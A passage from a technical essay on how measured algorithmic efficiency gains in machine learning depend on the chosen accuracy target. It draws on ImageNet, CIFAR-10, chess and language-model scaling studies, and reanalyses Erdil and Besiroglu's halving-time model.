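The ratio climbs to 19 at about 81% and then falls to 4 at 83.5%. The older networks change from row to row, so these figures don't show that efficiency gains peak at 81%. ResNet-50 was more than three years old when EfficientNet appeared, while AmoebaNet-C was nearly new. NASNet, AmoebaNet and PNASNet came from automated searches, as EfficientNet did. There had been less progress since the networks that reached 83%. Even within one row, the ratio can vary by a factor of two depending on which older network is the baseline.

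A fairer test compares EfficientNet with the same older family, ResNet, at both accuracy levels. At 76% top-1 accuracy, ResNet used 11 times as many FLOPs per image as EfficientNet. Tan and Le applied compound scaling to ResNet-50 and reached 78.8% with 16.7 billion FLOPs per image, 24 times the 0.70 billion that EfficientNet-B1 uses to reach 79.1%. EfficientNet's advantage more than doubled within three points of accuracy, even though the larger ResNet used a scaling method from 2019.

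These ratios compare FLOP per image, so converting them to training compute requires the number of epochs. *EfficientNetV2*, a later paper on a faster version of these networks, uses 350 epochs for the original EfficientNets, while PyTorch's recipe for ResNet-50 uses 90. If both networks train to the end of those schedules, B0's 10-fold advantage per image shrinks to 2.5-fold in training compute. Stopping as soon as the network reaches the target accuracy, as Hernandez and Brown do, avoids most of that reduction. Tan and Le do not report when their larger networks passed the accuracy of the older ones, so their ratios cannot be converted exactly to training compute.

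### Training times from 83% to 86%

Two papers from 2021 compare training times at even higher accuracy, using only ImageNet-1k images. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* introduced the NFNets, which don't use batch normalisation, and measured the time each training step takes on Google's TPU chips. The networks train for about the same number of steps, so the ratio of step times is close to the ratio of total training times. *EfficientNetV2* gives total training hours, converted to the same number of TPU cores. The first two rows of the table use the step times, and the others use the hours.

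| Older network | Newer network | Reduction in training time | Reduction in FLOP per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5 (83.7%) | NFNet-F0 (83.6%) | 6.1× | 0.8× |
| EfficientNet-B7 (84.7%) | NFNet-F1 (84.7%) | 8.8× | 1.0× |
| EfficientNet-B5 (83.7%) | EfficientNetV2-S (83.9%) | 6.1× | 1.1× |
| EfficientNet-B7 (84.7%) | EfficientNetV2-M (85.1%) | 10.7× | 1.6× |
| NFNet-F0 (83.6%) | EfficientNetV2-S (83.9%) | 1.3× | 1.4× |
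| NFNet-F2 (85.1%) | EfficientNetV2-M (85.1%) | 2.8× | 2.6× |
| NFNet-F3 (85.7%) | EfficientNetV2-L (85.7%) | 2.7× | 2.2× |

For each pair of families, the newer one's advantage is larger at about 85% than at about 84%. Between NFNet and EfficientNetV2, the advantage then stays level up to 85.7%. The increase is partly because the original EfficientNets use much larger input images as the models grow, which makes the largest ones very slow to train. The designers of the newer networks, who were aiming for high accuracy, also chose these comparisons.

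Most of the time savings do not come from using fewer FLOP. NFNet-F1 has about the same listed FLOP per image as EfficientNet-B7 but trains almost nine times as fast, because its operations suit the chips better. The listed figures somewhat understate the FLOP savings, since the newer networks train on smaller images than they are tested on. If the figure for NFNet-F1 is for test images, each training image takes about half as many operations, and training FLOP at 84.7% accuracy would fall by about half. *EfficientNetV2* starts training on very small images and enlarges them in stages, so a single FLOP figure per image cannot describe the whole run.

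The same mismatch between FLOP and training time affects the result at ResNet-50 level. In the NFNet measurements, a training step took 51 milliseconds for EfficientNet-B0 and 42 for ResNet-50, although EfficientNet-B0 needs only a tenth as many FLOP. Someone paying for chip time in 2021 would therefore have saved nothing per step by using EfficientNet-B0. *Revisiting ResNets* (2021) found that modernised ResNets were 1.7 to 2.7 times faster than EfficientNets on TPUs across the EfficientNets' range of accuracies.

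Comparisons of this kind have become rare. Recent papers that report the compute used to train on ImageNet-1k are often about self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from images without labels. *PhiJEPA* (2026), for example, reports 102 GPU-hours for its own method, 225 for the earlier I-JEPA and about 530 for iBOT. These figures are for training each network to completion rather than to a common accuracy, so they don't give an efficiency multiplier at a fixed target. The paper also notes that GPU-hours and FLOP give different ratios.

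### One benchmark with three targets

The CIFAR-10 speed contest allows a cleaner comparison because one researcher has published methods for three accuracy targets on the same chip. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) started with a small network for 94%, then enlarged it and trained it longer for 95% and 96%. Jordan's code repository, *CIFAR-10 Airbench*, lists later records for two of the targets.

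| Accuracy target | Time in the 2024 paper | Training compute (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Later record | Training compute (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 3.29 s | 0.36 | 2.59 s | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 10.4 s | 1.4 | none listed | – | – |
| 96% | 46.3 s | 7.2 | 27.3 s | 3.1 | 2.3 |

Each further point of accuracy takes four to five times as much compute. Going from 94% to 96% takes 20 times as much, although it removes only a third of the errors. Jordan found that compute and error rate lie roughly on a straight line on logarithmic axes. This relationship describes one set of methods at one time, so it doesn't by itself show whether progress is faster or slower at a higher target. That depends on how the compute needed to reach the target changes between an older method and a newer one.

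In the later records, the gain is larger at 96% than at 94%. The repository also lists a revised version of the original 96% method that needs only 4.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Even measured from that version, the gain at 96% is 1.6-fold, compared with 1.2-fold at 94%. The 94% record uses Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that sets how each training step changes the parameters), while the 96% record leaves out some of the training images. There is no later record at 95%. This probably reflects a lack of interest more than a lack of possible improvements, since the contest has concentrated on the other two targets.

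Only the 94% target has a long history. DawnBench used it from 2017, and it matches a 2011 estimate of human accuracy. A 2019 method took the equivalent of 10.4 seconds on Jordan's chip, and a 2023 method took 6.3. The record of 2.59 seconds is four times as fast as the 2019 method. For 96%, the repository's baseline is a standard ResNet-18, which takes 7 minutes and 32.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The record method needs a tenth of the compute and a fifteenth of the time. The 10-fold gain in compute can't be compared with the fourfold gain in speed at 94%, because the 96% baseline is a common default and the 94% baseline was already tuned for speed.

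Small differences in accuracy have a large effect on estimates of efficiency gains. One of Jordan's improvements is to mirror each training image in every second epoch instead of at random. In a 20-epoch run, this lowered the error rate from 6.26% to 6.13%. By Jordan's fitted curve, random mirroring would have needed 27% more epochs to match that, but a straight line between the measured points gives 52%. The testing method also affects the measured accuracy. Without averaging predictions over altered copies of each test image, Jordan's three methods reach only 93.2%, 94.4% and 95.6%.

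Papers from 2026 report little further progress at either 94% or 96% accuracy. At 94%, *Beyond Muon* (2026) found no meaningful time advantage for a newer optimiser. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) reports that its variant of Muon took 4.45 seconds on a consumer graphics card, compared with 3.68 for the ordinary version. At 96%, the AI agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) cut the time from 26.4 to 25.1 seconds. Part of that saving came from skipping most of the accuracy checks during training, which shortens the run without reducing the computation the network needs to learn.

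## Why can the multiplier change with the target?

An efficiency multiplier compares how much training compute two methods need to reach a single target accuracy. Each method has an accuracy-compute curve, which shows the accuracy it reaches with any amount of training compute. When compute is plotted on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the horizontal gap between the two curves at the target accuracy gives the multiplier. The gap is the same at every accuracy only if one curve is the other shifted horizontally. If one curve is steeper, or if the two level off at different accuracies, the multiplier depends on the target.

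### Three ways in which two curves can differ

Researchers often describe such curves with a formula for the error rate *e*:

$$e = E + A \times C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* is the training compute and *E* is the floor, the error that remains however much compute the method gets. *A* sets the size of the excess error above the floor, and the exponent α sets how quickly that excess shrinks as compute grows. If α is 0.5, for example, four times as much compute halves the excess. Solving for *C* gives the cost of reaching a target error:

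$$C(e) = \left(\frac{A}{e - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If two methods differ only in *A*, the multiplier is

$$M = \left(\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The target doesn't appear in this formula, so the multiplier is the same at every target. Halving *A* cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4 with α = 0.5, and by a factor of 1,024 with α = 0.1. The same improvement in error gives a much larger multiplier when the curves are flat.

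If the methods have the same floor but different exponents, the multiplier drifts with the target:

$$M(e) \propto (e - E)^{1/\alpha_{\text{new}} - 1/\alpha_{\text{old}}}$$

If α is 0.4 for the old method and 0.5 for the new one, the multiplier grows by 41% each time the target's excess error halves, or by 58% for each tenfold increase in the old method's compute. At easier targets the multiplier shrinks, until the curves cross and the old method needs less compute than the new one.

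The multiplier changes most with the target when the methods have different floors. In the following example, both methods have α = 0.5 and *A* = 1, but the old method's floor is 20% error and the new one's is 15%. Compute is in arbitrary units.

| Target error | Old method's compute | New method's compute | Efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 100 | 44 | 2.3 |
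| 25% | 400 | 100 | 4 |
| 21% | 10,000 | 278 | 36 |
| 20% | no finite amount | 400 | undefined |

The new method needs 2.8 times as much compute to reach 21% error as to reach 25%, while the old method needs 25 times as much. The multiplier would be about 2,600 at 20.1% error, and it grows without limit as the target approaches 20%. If the two methods were seven years apart, the same pair would give a doubling time of 130 months at 40% error and 16 months at 21%.

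AlexNet shows a mild version of this effect. Its accuracy had almost levelled off by the end of training, so a slightly lower target could have reduced the 44-fold gain considerably. Hernandez and Brown warn that some comparisons with older methods would only give "an astronomical number that might not have much meaning", and recommend looking at the whole curve in such cases. They give the example of DQN, an early program that learned to play video games, and suggest that enlarging it until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used.

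### Networks that are too large for the target

A curve can describe one network of fixed size or a design that comes in many sizes. A small network improves with little computation at first but soon levels off. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports this leveling off in speech recognition networks trained on growing amounts of audio. A network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. The best curve for a design therefore switches to larger networks as the target rises. A researcher who tests only one size may use a network that is far too large for an easy target or too small for a hard one.

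This matters for AlexNet-level accuracy because most of the later networks were designed for higher accuracy. Hernandez and Brown tested a smaller ResNet at this level. ResNet-50 is 1.4 times as deep and 1.2 times as wide, and it uses images with 1.3 times the resolution. Compute per image grows roughly in proportion to depth and to the squares of width and resolution, so the smaller network should have used about 3.4 times less compute per image. Its training compute was only 2.1 times lower, so it must have needed about 1.6 times as many epochs.

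A model of the wrong size for the target can raise or lower the multiplier. ResNet-50's excess size reduces its measured gain over AlexNet, and shrinking it raises that gain from 2.2-fold to about 4.7-fold, slightly more than GoogLeNet's. When ResNet-50 is the older method, as in the comparison with EfficientNet, its excess size inflates the gain at low targets. A multiplier can therefore fall as the target rises, even if the newer design has a steeper curve or a lower floor. Size probably also partly explains why VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

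This problem should affect the 44-fold gain less. Hernandez and Brown consider AlexNet the right size for its accuracy, and their tests with larger and smaller versions of EfficientNet-b0 and ShuffleNet v2 suggested that those two models were close to the right size too.

The multiplier can also depend on how researchers enlarge a network. Hernandez and Brown point out that increasing depth, width and image size together, as in the EfficientNets, can be at least five times as efficient as cruder ways of enlarging the same network. This method can't help much if the network is to stay small.

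### Adapting to larger computers

Paul Christiano (2021) drew a similar distinction for chess programs in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The effect of hardware is easy to separate from that of software, but it is harder to tell how much of the software progress is adaptation.

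Christiano proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on the hardware of its time, and the experimenter finds the least compute the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old program needs to win. Christiano imagined that the new program might need only 1% of the old hardware's compute, and the old program 10,000 times the modern hardware's. The same pair of programs would then have a multiplier of 100 at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new one.

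The first match measures improvement at the task the old program's designers optimised it for. It can understate software progress if people have since stopped working on that task. The second match also counts adaptation to larger computers. Measuring ImageNet efficiency at AlexNet-level accuracy corresponds to the first match, and asking how much compute AlexNet would need to reach a current network's accuracy corresponds to the second.

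*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) describes an earlier experiment close to the first match. Stockfish 8, a leading program, had a rating of 3,400 under tournament conditions and about 3,000 with the compute of a 1997 home computer. It would have needed only a 1994 processor to play at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat in 1997. The post estimates the gap at about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. In a comment on Christiano's post, the experimenter added that Leela, a chess program based on a neural network, gained slightly more from extra compute than traditional programs but did worse with little compute. Curves of playing strength against compute can therefore cross, so which program is more efficient depends on the level of play.

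### Controlled evidence from language models

The best controlled evidence for scale-dependent improvements comes from language models. Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM, which processes text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward, with the Transformer, which replaced it after 2017 and can use all the earlier text at once. They measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better.

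They trained both designs in many sizes on the same web text and tuned the learning rates the same way. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design, they took the lowest loss at each amount of compute, subtracted a floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest. The floor is the loss due to randomness in the text, which no model can predict, and it was close to 1.9 for both designs in separate fits.

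At a target of 3.4 above the floor, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At the harder target of 2.5, it needed 29 times less. The fitted exponents are 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With these values and a common floor, the formula for different exponents predicts that the multiplier grows 3.6-fold between the two targets, close to the 3.7-fold growth in the published figures.

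Most other changes had about the same effect at every scale. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements made to the Transformer since 2017, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. The choice of optimiser barely changed it either. One exception was the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, which researchers revised in 2022. By the study's calculation, the benefit of the new rule first shrinks and then grows as compute increases.

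The experiments were small. With 40 pieces of text per parameter, the largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, slightly less than AlexNet, and the largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷. According to the fitted line, an LSTM would need almost 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach the harder target, so even the 29-fold gain depends on extending that line to nearly ten times the compute of the largest LSTM run.

The larger estimates depend much more on extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. At 2023 budgets, around 10²² FLOP, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold from all the changes they considered, most of it from the Transformer. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction could lower this total to 485-fold or raise it to 35,860-fold, even if the curves stay fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where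 there are measurements. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises an earlier version of the study for extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude, and notes that the scale dependence might change with scale.

Better settings for the LSTM could also narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years studying how best to scale Transformers. Gundlach's team did confirm that a two-layer LSTM was worse than their single-layer one at every size. Their results are good evidence that the multiplier between these designs grows with compute, but weak evidence for how large it is at the compute budgets of large modern models.

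### The choice of reference method

When an improvement depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The models are trained with exponentially growing compute, but no new methods are invented during the series. Their efficiency multiplier over LSTMs still grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, while their multiplier over ordinary Transformers stays at 2.

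The 0% depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies in which this advantage grows with compute. One estimates it at 7-fold for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold for 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, the series would show some growth against ordinary Transformers too. Forethought also cites an advantage that shrinks with compute. Filtering low-quality text out of the training data helps at small scales, but one study found that with enough compute it is better not to filter.

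Hernandez and Brown used the same accuracy target for every year, so growth in the compute used by the largest networks did not by itself raise the multiplier. But a fixed target measures the efficiency gain at only one accuracy level. If the Transformer's gains are a guide, a comparison at AlexNet-level accuracy could miss most of the benefit of a design that works best with far more compute.

The baseline also matters for small improvements. When Gundlach and colleagues measured the four later Transformer improvements one at a time, the gains multiplied to 3.55. Reversing all four together changed efficiency by a factor of only 1.33 on the fitted curves, or 2.7 on individual training runs. The benefit of each change depended on which of the others were already in the model, so multiplying separate gains can overstate the total.

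### Estimates by capability level

Other researchers have used data on published models to check whether efficiency gains differ between performance levels. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many tests into one capability score and measures how fast the training compute needed to reach a given range of scores fell. Across ten overlapping ranges, the annual reduction runs from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

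The annual reduction varies irregularly with capability. It is 3- to 5-fold in the two lowest ranges, 300- to 400-fold in the next two, 10- to 40-fold in the four after that, and only 2-fold in the two highest. The two largest figures come from overlapping ranges with fewer than ten models each, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. A single model that used an unusually large amount of compute can distort a whole range. For instance, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly trend would give an annual reduction of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. Epoch AI mentions another estimate of this kind that reached 30,000-fold a year.

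This variation is mostly noise, so it can't show how progress depends on the target. The paper's main estimate, a 6-fold reduction a year, can't show it either, because it assumes that every model's capability rises equally fast with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that the true rate might differ between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, but it contains too little data to test this.

### How often does a better design change the slope?

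Earlier experiments suggested that better designs mostly shift the curve without changing its slope. Hestness and colleagues trained models for translation, language modelling, speech recognition and image classification on increasingly large shares of their datasets. In all four areas, error fell as a power of the number of training examples. Three designs for predicting words had exponents within 1% of 0.0656, although their structures clearly differed. Two speech-recognition designs had exponents within 0.7% of 0.299.

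A parallel shift can still save a lot of training data. In a language model that predicted single characters, changing the optimiser lowered the loss by about 5% and left the exponent at about 0.095. On such a flat curve, lowering the loss by 5% would otherwise take about 1.7 times as much training data. This multiplier would be the same at every target.

Hestness and colleagues trained ResNets with 10 to 200 layers on ImageNet, using between 1 and 800 images per class. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the networks did little better than guessing. Beyond that, error fell as a power law in the number of images, with an exponent of 0.309 for top-1 error and 0.488 for top-5 error. Halving the top-1 error would therefore take about 9 times as many images, and halving the top-5 error about 4 times as many.

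This ImageNet experiment can't show whether newer designs have steeper curves, because it covers only ResNets. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) compared 14 architectures, including variants of ResNet and DenseNet. The exponent clearly depended on the dataset and depended less strongly on the architecture, but the curve's height could differ between architectures.

Both studies measure error against the amount of training data. Designs with equal slopes on that measure can have different slopes against compute, because compute also depends on how large the network has to be for a given amount of data. In the word-prediction experiments of Hestness and colleagues, the best network size grew in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power of 0.69 for two designs and 0.78 for the third. All three have the same slope against data, but if compute is proportional to network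 size times data, the third design's curve is about 5% flatter against compute. That would change the multiplier by only about 12% over a tenfold increase in compute.

These results don't contradict the comparison of Transformers and LSTMs. All the word-prediction models that Hestness and colleagues tested were recurrent networks, which include LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues also found that most changes barely affected the slope, and they cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol in which Transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs. Slope changes seem uncommon, but a single one can account for much of the measured progress once compute has grown enough.

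Tan and Le's published figures allow a rough check for image models. From EfficientNet-B0 to B1, error falls from 22.9% to 20.9% while compute per image rises 1.8-fold, which gives an exponent of about 0.16 if the error floor is zero. From ResNet-50 to the larger ResNet that Tan and Le built, error falls from 24.0% to 21.2% while compute per image rises about fourfold, which gives an exponent of about 0.09 under the same assumption. These exponents also apply to training compute if each family uses a fixed number of epochs. EfficientNet's curve is therefore steeper at this level of accuracy, which is why its advantage over ResNet grew from 11-fold to 24-fold within three points of accuracy.

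ResNet's flatter curve could come from a smaller α or from a higher floor, and two networks are too few to tell which. Any curve with a floor looks flatter as it approaches the floor. EfficientNet's own curve, for example, flattens to an exponent of about 0.07 between B1 and B7.

The CIFAR-10 speed contest also leaves it unclear whether the exponent or the floor changed. Assuming a floor of zero again, Jordan's original methods for 94% and 96% accuracy imply an exponent of about 0.135, and the later records imply about 0.17. The newer curve is steeper between those two targets, but the two records use different improvements, and a lower floor would produce the same pattern. Which explanation is right matters most at higher targets. If the older method has a smaller exponent, it would need steadily more compute relative to the newer one, whereas if it has a higher floor, it would at some point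 stop reaching the target at all.

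## How much does the halving time vary between 60% and 88% accuracy?

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed to reach 60% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halves every 0.67 months. This 11.5-fold difference is the source of the claim that the choice of target changes the measured pace of progress about tenfold. But the halving time only falls from 7.7 to 5.4 months between 60% and 84%. The rest of the drop comes from the 88% target, which, according to their fitted model, no amount of compute can reach with the standard training set.

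### The fitted model

Erdil and Besiroglu extended an existing dataset to 124 published ImageNet models, taking at most three of the best from each paper. Their statistical model treats top-1 accuracy *P* as the product of two terms, one for compute and one for data:

$$P = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. *C* is effective compute and *D* is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale:

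$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{Year}} (\text{Year} - 2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln(\text{compute})$$

$$D = \beta_1 + \beta_{\text{Year}} (\text{Year} - 2012) + \beta_{\text{data}} \ln(\text{data})$$

Compute is measured in multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and data in multiples of the 1.28 million images in ImageNet-1k. The two yearly terms represent improvements in how efficiently a network uses its compute, in one case, and its images, in the other.

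| Coefficient | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ (starting level, compute) | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| α for each year | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| α for compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| β₁ (starting level, data) | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| β for each year | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
| β for data | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

For AlexNet, the two logarithms and the year count are all zero, so the predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856 = 60.7%. The model also includes random noise, which amounts to just under two percentage points at 80% accuracy.

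The intervals come from bootstrapping, or refitting the model to random resamples of the dataset to see how much the coefficients vary. With only 100 resamples, the ends of a 95% interval depend on the two or three most extreme fits on each side. These are 95% intervals according to the paper's table, but 90% intervals according to its text.

The dataset is small for a model with this many coefficients, so quite different sets of coefficients fit it about equally well. In 2% to 5% of resamples, one of the alternatives fits best. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore added prior assumptions that pull the coefficients towards zero. Without these assumptions, about 5% of the resamples gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. They also had too few early networks to estimate a separate rate of improvement for each year, so they assumed a constant one. Their results therefore can't show whether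 progress sped up or slowed down.

### The nine-month estimate

In this model, a year of better methods adds 0.159 to *C*. Doubling the physical compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. The halving time in months is therefore

$$T = 12 \ln 2 \times \frac{\alpha_{\text{compute}}}{\alpha_{\text{Year}}}$$

The coefficients in the table give a halving time of 8.1 months. The published figure of 8.95 months is the average over the bootstrap fits, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. An 8.95-month halving time means efficiency improves 2.5-fold per year, and the interval corresponds to yearly gains from 1.4-fold to 10-fold.

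The paper also states that better methods expand effective compute by about 101% a year. This is a logarithmic rate, so it corresponds to a 2.7-fold gain each year and a doubling time of 8.2 months, in line with the other estimates. An ordinary 101% annual increase would mean a doubling time of about 12 months.

The nine-month figure uses only the compute coefficients, so it is not specific to any accuracy target. Erdil and Besiroglu considered it reasonable to use only these coefficients because better use of data seemed to matter much less. They used Shapley values to split the gain in accuracy between pairs of well-known networks into contributions from compute, data and better methods. A Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, better use of compute accounted for 59.7% of the gain and better use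 of data for 5.2%.

In the same analysis, better methods account for 65% of the gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50 but only 44% of the gain from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a much larger and more accurate network. This smaller share at higher accuracy is compatible with the faster halving at high targets. The shares describe networks that people trained, and the more accurate ones used far more compute and often more data. The halving times come from the model's estimates of the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in each year.

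### Rebuilding the table of halving times

Erdil and Besiroglu list halving times for five targets in an appendix but don't give the years or the dataset size behind them. The published coefficients are enough to rebuild most of the list. For a target *a*, the compute term has to equal *a*/σ(*D*), and solving for compute gives

$$\ln(\text{compute}) = \frac{\sigma^{-1}\left(\frac{a}{\sigma(D)}\right) - \alpha_1 - \alpha_{\text{Year}}(\text{Year} - 2012)}{\alpha_{\text{compute}}}$$

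where σ⁻¹ is the inverse of σ. Working this out for 2012 and 2022 gives the efficiency multiplier over ten years, and from it the average halving time. Only the second column below comes from the paper. The other figures are a recalculation that assumes ImageNet-1k as the training data throughout.

| Top-1 target | Published halving time (months) | Recalculated (months) | Compute needed in 2012 (FLOP) | Compute needed in 2022 (FLOP) | Ten-year multiplier |
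|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 7.7 | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ | 7.1 × 10¹² | 52,000 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 7.4 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 71,000 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 6.7 | 4.6 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 260,000 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 5.2 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 8 million |
| 88% | 0.67 | none | no finite amount | no finite amount | undefined |

The first four rows match the published values to within about 2%, so the assumptions are probably close to the paper's. Rounded coefficients or a slightly different period could explain the small differences.

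The halving times in these four rows are similar, but small differences in pace compound over ten years, so the multiplier at 84% is about 155 times the multiplier at 60%. The choice of target therefore changes the total gain by far more than tenfold, even without the 88% row.

Almost none of these compute figures correspond to networks that anyone trained. The model's estimate for 84% accuracy in 2012 is 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 450 million times AlexNet's training compute. Its estimate for 60% accuracy in 2022 allows 5.5 million operations per training image over the whole run, but ShuffleNet v2, one of the most efficient networks in Hernandez and Brown's study, needs 140 million multiply-add operations to process one image once.

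Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate how the model can fail far from its data with a training run that has more images than arithmetic operations, for which the formula would still predict an accuracy. In a discussion included in the LessWrong summary of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one of the paper's authors was fairly comfortable using the model to estimate the previous decade's progress, but would not trust it outside the range of its data, mainly because the dataset is small and not diverse enough.

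### The ceiling and the 88% target

Predicted accuracy can never exceed σ(*D*), however much compute a network gets, because σ(*C*) is at most 1. With ImageNet-1k as the training data, this ceiling is σ(1.783) = 85.6% in 2012 and rises to σ(1.973) = 87.8% in 2022 through better data use. It doesn't reach 88% until early 2023, so the paper's figure of 0.67 months must depend on a later date, more training images or different coefficients.

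The halving time at a single moment shows why a target close to the ceiling gives such extreme results. If *s* is the ceiling σ(*D*), then

$$T(a) = \frac{12 \ln 2 \times \alpha_{\text{compute}}}{\alpha_{\text{Year}} + \beta_{\text{Year}} \times \frac{s(1-s)}{s-a}}$$

The denominator of the last fraction contains *s* − *a*, the gap between the ceiling and the target. At 60%, this gap is so wide that the yearly data term barely changes the result. At 84%, the gap in 2012 is only 1.6 points, so the data term contributes almost as much as the compute term, and the halving time is 4.2 months. By 2022, the gap has widened to 3.8 points and the halving time has lengthened to 6.0 months. The published figure of 5.35 months averages over this slowdown, which occurs even though the model assumes a constant yearly improvement in methods.

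A halving time of 0.67 months requires a ceiling about 0.11 points above the target. The model's ceiling is much too uncertain to support a result that depends on a difference that small. The interval for β₁ alone allows a 2012 ceiling anywhere between 77% and 91%. If the ceiling were 91% and the other coefficients stayed the same, the halving time would be 6.5 months at 88% accuracy and 7.8 months at 60%, and the tenfold range would disappear. This is only an illustration, because the coefficients are not independent.

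The halving time at 88% also depends on how many images the networks can use. According to the coefficients, a network in 2012 would have needed 28 times as many images as ImageNet-1k contains to reach 88% at all. With 30 times as many images throughout 2012 to 2022, the calculated halving time is 2.5 months, and with 100 times as many it is 4.7 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu presumably chose 88% because it was close to the best results of the time. They mention a 2021 network that reached about 87% without extra training data. The model's ceiling for that year is 87.6%, and its central prediction for reaching 87% is 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than a thousand times the 10²² FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues use as a typical amount of compute for notable language models in 2023. The 2021 result suggests that the fitted curve flattens too early, though it does not refute the model, because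 the noise term allows individual networks to beat the central prediction.

A pace of one halving every 0.67 months would reduce the compute needed about 250,000-fold in a year. Nevertheless, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* and the paper both use the 88% row to support a general claim that estimates made with Hernandez and Brown's method might vary about tenfold with the target. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that range from their own fitted model, not by applying Hernandez and Brown's method to new targets.

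### Why the target matters at all in this model

All the variation in halving time between targets comes from the yearly data coefficient, which is small (0.019) and not statistically distinguishable from zero. If it were zero, the second term in the denominator of the last formula would vanish, and every reachable target would have the same halving time of 8.1 months.

Recalculating the halving times with the two ends of its interval, and leaving everything else unchanged, gives very different patterns:

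| Yearly data coefficient | 60% target | 70% target | 80% target | 84% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.036 | 9.3 months | 10.7 months | compute needed rises | out of reach by 2022 |
| 0 | 8.1 months | 8.1 months | 8.1 months | 8.1 months |
| 0.019 (estimate) | 7.7 months | 7.4 months | 6.7 months | 5.2 months |
| 0.089 | 6.9 months | 6.4 months | 5.2 months | 3.8 months |

At the lower end, the ceiling falls over time, and progress is slower at higher targets. A falling ceiling is not very plausible, since it would mean that researchers had become worse at learning from the same images. But the data don't rule it out, so they don't establish whether progress is faster or slower at higher targets.

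The coefficient is so uncertain because the networks vary too little in their training data. According to the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, more than half of them used exactly the same training set, which makes the model "highly uncertain about the dataset side of things". Most networks with extra data trained first on a larger and more varied collection and then on ImageNet-1k, which is different from having more ImageNet images. An attempt to include this difference in the model did not improve the fit.

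Other mechanisms could make the multiplier depend on the target, but the formula excludes them. It has a single compute coefficient for all years, so it cannot give a new design a steeper accuracy-compute curve than an old one. In the formula, a better method is equivalent to the same multiple of physical compute at every run size. In the same discussion, the author says the researchers assumed this rather than inferring it from the data, and expects the assumption to fail when a network combines very good methods with very little compute, or the reverse.

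The table can't show whether scale-dependent improvements matter in image classification, because the model assumes there are none. The halving time varies in the table only because the ceiling rises, and the evidence for that rise is weak.

### Nine months or sixteen?

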